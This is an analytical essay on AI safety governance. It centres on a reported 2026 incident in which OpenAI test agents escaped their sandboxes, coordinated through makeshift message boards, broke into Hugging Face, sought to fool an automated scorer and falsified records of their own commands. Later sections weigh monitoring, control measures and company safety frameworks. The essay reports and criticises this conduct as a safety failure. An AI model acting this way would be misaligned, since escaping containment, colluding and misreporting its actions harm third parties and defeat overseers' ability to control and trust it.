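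Limited staff use is easier to defend because employees can know that a model is experimental, and the company can watch a small group closely. But limiting who uses a model does not necessarily limit whom it affects. The long-running model published one of its results on a public website against instructions, and other researchers had used the result by the time OpenAI closed the submission. The effect was harmless, perhaps useful. The model published the result during an evaluation, so longer tests could presumably have revealed at least some of the problem before staff relied on the model.

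Gradual release also depends on the first failure being small enough to learn from. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in about a day, but the physicists at Los Alamos could not have run a small test of whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. If a model could cause a catastrophe the first time it fails, its developer needs good reasons to think it is safe before anyone uses it.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. OpenAI still relies on staged safeguards too. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, describes sandboxes for research, then alignment tests and close monitoring for staff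 use, then further protections for public release.

That month OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These outside groups may notice a missing test that OpenAI's staff have overlooked. In April 2025, however, some of the staff noticed that something was wrong and were overruled. The same could happen to an outside assessor without the power to stop a launch.

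## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A much more serious failure happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking ability left their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI team had noticed agents breaking some of the same rules about six weeks earlier, but the company again carried on.

Most of what outsiders know about the warnings comes from two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August, a long technical report and a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, examined what the agents did but did not cover what OpenAI's staff knew.

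### What OpenAI expected

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. To choose safeguards for its models, OpenAI wanted to know what they could do at their most capable, so it switched off some of the protections that its customers' versions have. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant it to work alone. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch it from an internal service that many of them shared.

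OpenAI had anticipated some of the dangers. Its technical report says the controls were meant to prevent unauthorised network traffic and contact with forbidden destinations, among other things. The company had also tested the sandbox. The report does not mention any plan for agents in separate sandboxes finding one another through the shared service and pooling their work. OpenAI had probably not imagined that part of the danger before May 2026, but its staff saw it happening that month, so the company cannot use that excuse for the period afterwards.

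### The warnings of May and June

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on the shared service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, and the service gradually became a message board. OpenAI reconstructed these first steps only after the attack.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI has not said which team it was, whom it told or what it did next. News of the message board did not reach the leaders who had to deal with the consequences in July.

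On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and correctly concluded that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers two weeks later.

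### The outage and the restart

The agents used the shared service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. After an alert the next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline within hours, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI reported one of these weaknesses to the company that makes the software on 6 July, and restarted its own cybersecurity tests the next day.

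This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a break-in. But the leaders responsible for it did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, so they repaired the service and left the models alone. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one.

Those leaders might well have decided differently if they had known what the responders of 27 June knew. Fixing a security flaw makes sense if an agent has found one, but if agents have been swapping methods for six weeks, partly during training, the models may have learned a habit that will persist when they encounter other restrictions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that built the second board came from a model that had trained while the first board was in use.

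### How OpenAI found out

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July another security alert pointed to unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had also attacked. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI stopped the tests and announced its involvement on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the time between the breach and the discovery at a week.

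The attack on Hugging Face never set off an alarm at OpenAI that led anyone to Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have learned of its part from the victim. (Also on 20 July, OpenAI published its fairly reassuring account of the earlier long-running model.)

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. The outside investigators found that about 1,200 of them communicated on the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company confirmed the 700 figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

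The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total, took no payment and read over a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, according to *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026). That period leaves out the late-May observation and the advice of 27 June, so OpenAI's account is the only one of either.

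### Why nobody was monitoring the tests

OpenAI already had a tool, *chain-of-thought monitoring*, that could have caught the agents. An automated system reads the reasoning a model writes while it works, along with its actions, and flags anything worrying. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably not allowed.

The company used such monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, where a capable model has access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A test inside a sandbox presumably looked safer because the sandbox was supposed to cut off that access. But this reasoning made one safeguard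 depend on another, so if the sandbox failed, nobody would be watching the agents that got out.

Cost may also have been a factor. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company already knew what to look for when it refined at least the monitors used in its investigation. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Those experiments are preliminary, according to the technical report.

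A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI did receive an alert, on 27 June, and the staff who understood it let the run continue. More alerts would not have helped if staff had responded to them in the same way. When responders receive one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI now gives them 30 minutes to show that it is false and expects them to pause the work if they can't. The June alert was genuine, so under this rule they should have paused the run, provided that the system had ranked it among the most severe.

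### The tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Agents with such tasks rarely gave up. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to test the limits of its sandbox and find the other agents. The agent that started the main board in July and the one that left the note on 12 May had both been given impossible tasks.

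The ExploitGym paper had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's own results were consistent with that. OpenAI could have removed the 198 tasks, but a task that no current model can solve may show how much better the next model is, and a test without such tasks cannot measure the most capable models. OpenAI could have kept them and given the agents an acceptable way to stop. It now rewards models in training for saying that a task looks broken or impossible.

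Training had also taught some of this behaviour to the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often as the run went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program it was not allowed to see. It obtained the program, copied it and earned a high reward. Hamilton's imaginary drone learned to attack its operator in much the same way.

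### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. After the investigation, she published a list of five things she had got very wrong at the start. The attack itself did not surprise her, because OpenAI had already announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

She had first misjudged its size, assuming that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had created several helpers. She thought reports that agents were "leaving notes" for each other might be a garbled description of the summaries agents write for themselves, or might mean that agents had occasionally come across each other's files. She instead found several active message boards.

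Her third mistake was about motive. She expected the agents to be stealing answers, but they had found a way to produce the answers within hours. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. (They were wrong about the scorer, which made no such check.)

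Cotra had not expected to find the last two behaviours on the list. Agents helped one another even when this did nothing for their own tasks, and some took part in experiments that risked making them fail. They also put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, an agent had run one command and made it look as if it had run another. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but they could also have deceived a person reading the transcript. Cotra and her colleagues discovered this on the second-to-last day.

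Hindsight bias is unlikely to have produced this list, because it makes people overestimate how much they foresaw, and Cotra remembers foreseeing little.

The second item may also help explain the advice of 27 June. If Cotra could still picture something trivial when she heard, after the attack, about agents leaving notes, an on-call engineer could have done the same before it. This is a guess, and it does not fully explain the advice, since the responders also knew that the agents were getting into the network.

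Cotra thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. METR had studied that possibility earlier in the year. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large operation from a company actively looking for one, but warned that this could change without better security and monitoring.

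Nobody can measure the distance to an AI takeover, so "more than half" is best read as an expression of her alarm. Her forecast about hidden operations is more useful because people can check it.

### A rare confluence of events

OpenAI's technical report describes an "outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events were impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages that drew other models away from their own tasks. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, some people at OpenAI see the attack as a one-off because the company has improved its controls and the test was unusual and used an unreleased model.

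OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the most severe the company had seen. OpenAI had removed protections that it keeps in the versions its customers use. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. An attack of the same size may well be rare now that OpenAI has fixed those weaknesses.

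The first of the three events made the other two much more likely, although the word "confluence" suggests that they coincided by chance. An agent with an impossible task works for longer, which makes it more likely to look for help, and agents came to leave messages while looking for help. If each event occurred independently in one test out of a hundred, all three would occur together in one test out of a million. Because the events are linked, they would occur together much more often than that. The first event was also common, since more than a fifth of the tasks in ExploitGym were impossible. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection when the report came out.

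The sequence had also happened before. Agents whose tasks were blocked started the first message board in May, and an agent with an impossible task started another within about a day of the July restart.

Other developers have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta found their models escaping sandboxes, and that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests. By late September, Kahn writes, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

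Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that an outside evaluator would consider a problem. The total includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. In an experiment where an Anthropic model could finish its task only by escaping its sandbox, it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate of misbehavior produces many incidents.

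The evidence suggests that the factors that contributed to the incident are common, but that the result was unusually bad. Those factors matter more than the result to a company deciding what to fix.

### Zvi Mowshowitz on security culture

Mowshowitz saw the incident as a complete failure of security culture. He had believed that OpenAI's leaders knew in July that their models had trained with access to a message board, and restarted the tests anyway. He learned from the August report that they had not known, but he was not reassured, because staff had at least twice seen agents communicating when they should not have been able to, and apparently nobody had thought it important enough to tell the people in charge.

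He also noticed that OpenAI's summary says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report, published the same day, says they "could have".

The staff have a possible defence, similar to the one Perrow made for the managers who neglected the memo before Three Mile Island. A test that asks models to hack software will set off security alarms, and stopping every test that did so would soon end the testing. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its staff handled that June, but if there were hundreds, this one may have looked ordinary.

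But the defence is stronger for an alert that nobody has investigated. At Three Mile Island the memo sat in a queue, whereas OpenAI's responders had looked into this alert and found agents cooperating across sandboxes that should have kept them apart. That finding ought to have stood out, even among hundreds of alerts. Staff may have become so used to models testing their limits that one more case no longer seemed unusual, which would be normalisation of deviance.

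OpenAI has not published their reasons, which would settle much of this. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had called on OpenAI to show "radical transparency". The technical report describes in great detail what the agents did, hour by hour in places, but gives the decision of 27 June one sentence. More may come out, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Messages that staff wrote on the day would be better evidence than their memories now.

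Based on what is known, the incident fits mainly under "not acted on". The advice of 27 June is closer to "dismissed", because the people who gave it understood at least part of the danger. The leaders who approved the restart are a different case, because the warning never reached them.

### The comparison with 11 September

Jen Easterly, who led the US government's cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, compares the summer of 2026 with the summer of 2001, when, in the words of the CIA's director, the system was "blinking red". Her column, Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), appeared the day before OpenAI's report. In it, she argues that the signs of a disaster are often visible, but nobody combines them into a picture that makes people act. She wants senior officials and AI companies to meet every week to put the signs together.

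The report published the next day supported Easterly more strongly than she could have known. One group at OpenAI had seen the message board in May and another had traced it in June, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know it existed. Easterly borrows the phrase "failure of imagination" from the 9/11 Commission, but it fits this incident about as badly as it fit 9/11, because people at OpenAI had already seen agents communicating.

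The two cases differ in what each institution could do about the danger. In 2001 the clues were spread across several government agencies and concerned an enemy's secret plans. OpenAI's clues were all inside one company and concerned its own software, running on computers it controlled. The FBI could not simply shut down al-Qaeda, but OpenAI could have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June and restarted it a week later with little disruption. The evidence for taking such an easy precaution did not have to be very strong.

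Easterly accepts that most warnings do not justify drastic action and that the important ones look clearer afterwards. But some of this danger was fairly clear beforehand. The security company Irregular had given AI agents routine office jobs, such as research and backups, on a simulated company network. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* reports that the agents began hacking the network without being asked. OpenAI's agents had been asked to hack something, so it was even easier to foresee that they might hack the wrong thing.

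### Can anyone list every misbehaviour?

AI executives and safety researchers told Mills they have limited confidence that any company can prevent all such behaviour. The newest models are so persistent that a developer who wants to restrict them has to think of every way they might go wrong, and a model often gets past a restriction by a method no one had considered.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about methods. The agents used several previously unknown weaknesses, including some in software that companies around the world rely on, so OpenAI could not have listed them in April.

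But a developer can detect that an agent has got out without having predicted how. A rule such as "stop the run if agents in separate sandboxes communicate" would have covered both message boards, however the agents had built them. OpenAI's monitors work roughly like this, looking for kinds of behaviour such as unauthorised access or data theft. A developer still has to choose which kinds to look for and could leave one out, as OpenAI had once left out sycophancy. However, a list of behaviours is much shorter than a list of escape methods, and by the end of May OpenAI's staff had seen two of the behaviours that belonged on it.

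So the argument is a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone. It is a poor explanation of what happened in June.

### The pauses of August and September

Immediately after the discovery, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then decided case by case what could resume. Finding every copy of the model took longer. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down the whole family of models, but six days later they had to shut down a version they had missed.

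On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Kahn dates the start of this pause to late July. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its reports on 26 August. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

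OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack, and the other was early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be dangerously good at hacking. It is therefore hard to say how long OpenAI would have paused for the attack alone. (The company also began revising its safety rules.)

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that she argued companies do not need a fixed delay, as long as they give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Axios pointed out that nothing guarantees they will. A company that sets its own standard also decides when it has met that standard, and it does so under pressure from competitors that may not be waiting.

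On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its new controls, a research model that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown system failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

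OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether while it worked on the problem. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

The September escape did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI noticed it in minutes instead of days. The new monitoring worked, but the sandbox and the automatic shutdown did not. OpenAI had said in its August technical report that it was developing tools to find and halt tests anywhere in the company. Those tools should help with a failure like September's, but on 27 June the staff were already able to end the run and advised that they did not need to.

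## What AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to look for

Throughout the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a published *safety framework*, a policy on severe risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to 2023, when METR proposed it and a first company tried it out. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and by December 2025 twelve had published theirs.

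In a safety framework, an AI company lists the dangers its models could pose, much as engineers list a water tank's dangers before they sell it. The company also specifies how capable a model would have to be to pose each danger and which safeguards it will need by then. It can put off expensive safeguards until its tests show that a model needs them. This works only if the company has listed the right dangers and notices in time that a model has become capable enough to pose one of them.

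### From hacking to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three *tracked categories*: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

For each category, OpenAI first works out a *threat model*, which describes how a model's abilities could lead to that harm. In cybersecurity, for example, the skilled work required for a large attack limits attackers, and a model could do that work for them. OpenAI then sets two *capability thresholds*. A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit weaknesses that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown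 flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

Next, OpenAI's staff test their models for these abilities and try to get the best performance from each. A model that reaches High needs tighter security, protection against misuse before its release, and protection against its own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends what to do. The company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

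OpenAI went through all these steps with Astra. In April 2025 it wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. By December it was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. The first signs that Astra might be Critical came in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was, making Astra the first model to receive that rating.

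But in 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need, and had promised only to halt development until it had specified them. In August 2026 the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to stop, as intended, but the company was still rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Dangers outside the categories

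OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure the AI capability that would cause it. The harm must also be impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or irreparable.

OpenAI published these criteria on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users. The flattery would not have met the criteria, because any harm it did built up over weeks of conversation and affected people one at a time. It is reasonable for a policy about catastrophes to exclude smaller harms, but some other process then has to catch them, and OpenAI's launch checks did not catch the flattery.

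OpenAI keeps a second list, called *research categories*, for dangers that might be severe but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. These dangers include models working for a long time without human direction, hiding their abilities during tests, and undermining their safeguards. OpenAI promises to study them and develop ways to measure them. If a model is rated High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI must also show that the model's safeguards would hold up against some of these dangers.

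Much of what happened in the July 2026 breach was on this second list. OpenAI had also warned, in its entry on cybersecurity, that a model able to act alone and get around sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. So OpenAI's policy described the general danger fifteen months before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI sets no thresholds for research categories and, unlike with the tracked categories, does not promise to measure them at each release.

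Requiring dangers to be measurable makes sense in a policy that bases decisions on test results. But it also means that the dangers people understand least get the least attention, much as nuclear planners left out fire because they thought it too hard to predict.

Other companies' lists are similar. According to METR's summary, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological weapons, but only about five list some form of a model acting outside its developer's control, and two list manipulation.

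### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, graded the same twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

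| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks. To score well, a framework had to commit the company to *open-ended red teaming*, in which testers look for risks without a fixed list. Most companies instead described how they would test for the categories of risk they had already chosen.

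Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's documents may not reflect what it does, and that they graded whether a commitment was present, not its quality. A company can therefore do open-ended testing without getting credit for it. The expert testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o were doing something quite close to open-ended testing. Their case also suggests why a written commitment matters, because nothing obliged OpenAI to act on such a finding.

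The grading criteria follow an earlier proposal by a group that included one of the assessors, so a low score may partly reflect a company's disagreement with SaferAI about how to manage risk. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But different weights would hardly change the scores, which are near zero for most of the industry.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven scored zero for internal audit. The scores describe the frameworks as of late 2025. OpenAI has since published a second framework and begun to rewrite its first.

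### What the law requires

OpenAI wrote the second framework because of two new sets of legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. For each systemic risk that a company has identified, the Code requires it to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. The company therefore has to describe the next level of danger before its model reaches it. This is useful, but the requirement covers only risks that the company has already identified.

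California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how they define and assess the thresholds that would show whether a model could cause a catastrophe. According to Stelling and colleagues, it must also cover models that a company uses only internally, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. What counts as a violation is still unclear. The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" where a company would have to do something costly, such as pausing development.

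OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of duties. It sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of dangers. Loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls or doing something that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a person did it.

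The new coverage is more limited than the list suggests. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". The framework applies to released models but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is a model getting around oversight. It is unclear whether a training run or a test would count. OpenAI published the framework (OpenAI, 2026) on 28 May, about two days after one of its teams noticed the agents' message board.

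### Unjustified confidence

In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a more basic criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They think that artificial superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. They compare developers to people walking through a minefield, who have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on the ones they still can't detect. In the five frameworks they read, they found reasonable attempts at the first task, a little on the second and almost nothing on the third.

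Collman and colleagues' best example is from Anthropic, which had promised to make a "compelling case" that none of the dangers it was not testing for posed a substantial risk. In the same document, it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody yet understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company may leave out a danger if it can show that the risk is small, but that poor understanding of the danger does not show this. Their objection seems right, and it applies equally to OpenAI's research categories.

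They also describe how oil companies treat a risk as "unknown" if the company did not expect it, even if somebody there knew about it. By that definition, the agents' message board was an unknown risk at OpenAI until July 2026, although staff had seen it in May. People who investigate accidents and near misses in the oil industry have to turn such risks into known ones, each with a plan or a manager's signature.

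Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk from their work, including the chance that they have overlooked a danger, and to stop when that risk exceeds the expected benefit. It is hard to find a basis for such an estimate, and Compton's figure of three in a million shows how easily a guess can be mistaken for a calculation. Collman and colleagues answer that even a guess is worth publishing, because others can criticise it and the company can revise it as it learns more. However, the estimate would not show which danger the company had overlooked.

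Some of the criticism is now out of date. Collman and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework, which the company replaced that same month. They also criticized companies for treating a test score as the most a model can do. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and says it has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

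### Safety cases

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both refer to *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. The developer has to show why the system is safe instead of waiting for someone to find a fault. A sound argument should also help with dangers nobody has listed.

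Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in safety engineering and law at the University of York, say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. Aircraft engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the aircraft is retired. The aircraft is safe because of the decisions they made along the way, and test flights are only one part of the argument. AI developers mostly start a safety case once the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous.

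The GPT-4o update shows what can go wrong with this kind of argument. OpenAI had good test results, but no test for sycophancy. Feakins and colleagues found a similar weakness in a published safety case template, where the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack rested on evidence without any argument for why that evidence was enough. They want developers to consider hazards earlier, for example when deciding what to leave out of the training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't follow.

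Aircraft engineers have an advantage because they choose what each part of an aircraft will do, whereas AI developers train a model and then find out what it can do. OpenAI similarly wrote in September 2026 that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Its proposal to require safety cases during training, with guidelines on how to investigate a model's misbehaviour, partly addresses the York group's complaint about timing. The group also objects to separate safety cases for separate stages of development, because a decision at one stage can cause trouble at another, so it would probably not be satisfied.

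### The case for flexible rules

Companies have a serious argument for leaving their commitments loose. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft says it describes its thresholds in words rather than numbers because this offers "important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess these risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, asks governments to adopt agreed safeguards now and strengthen them as models improve. If a law had fixed the list of risks in April 2025 to the three categories OpenAI was tracking, it would have left out loss of control.

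The York group partly agrees. Safety cases come from a tradition in which the regulator sets a goal and the company argues that it has met it, and Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn such arguments into fixed standards. But in that tradition someone outside the company examines the argument. AI companies mostly revise their frameworks by themselves, and Stelling and colleagues point out that unless each change is recorded and explained, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic, for example, once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, and Collman and colleagues noticed that a later version of its framework omitted the promise.

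Several companies also judge the risk from their models relative to models competitors have already released. Each company can then cite another's release to justify its own, and standards can fall across the industry without any company deciding to lower them.

### OpenAI's rules of November 2026

The rules OpenAI published on 18 November 2026 rely less on a list of dangers. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI reviews both a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before its public release.

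During research, OpenAI assumes it can't rely on a model to behave well. It trains frontier models without internet access. Campbell (2026) reported this change in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Three barriers separate the models from the outside: the sandbox, a virtual machine around it, and a network boundary around the whole group of computers. OpenAI's own strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically alerts the security team and stops the work.

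Staff can also stop a model through a central system called the Control Room, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. It does this in the system that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build an off switch into each program. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models stop producing output.

These measures could help against a danger that nobody has described, because a network boundary blocks a model's attempts to leave, whatever causes them. The automatic stop also takes one decision away from staff like those who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June. But it only covers contact with the internet, so a monitor still has to recognise other kinds of trouble.

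The protection is weaker once staff start using a model in their work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Before this stage, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how the model tends to behave. The replays may reveal unexpected behavior, but only behavior that can occur in the kind of work staff have already done.

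Any OpenAI employee can also now propose that the company disclose an incident, whether or not it caused harm. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. A team that noticed agents leaving messages for each other could use this procedure to report it. However, the procedure is about what to publish, and the group that settles disagreements is part of the company.

### How well people foresee what AI will be able to do

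A company that sets a threshold expects to have its safeguards ready when a model reaches it. The company therefore needs a fair idea of how fast models are improving, and most forecasters have recently been wrong about that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

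In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. Models reached 53% a year early. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

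Todd blames part of his own error on misreading small numbers. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, though it looks trivial, and he now thinks of it as the same progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model scores 4% on a hacking test, the company's threshold is 32%, and scores double every four months. The model will reach the threshold in a year, although its score rises by only four points in the first four months.

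Todd's method makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. Many of the predictions he assessed were for the end of December, but he was writing in October, when it could already be clear that a forecast had predicted too little progress but not that it had predicted too much. Some people did expect too much. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised their estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic growth.

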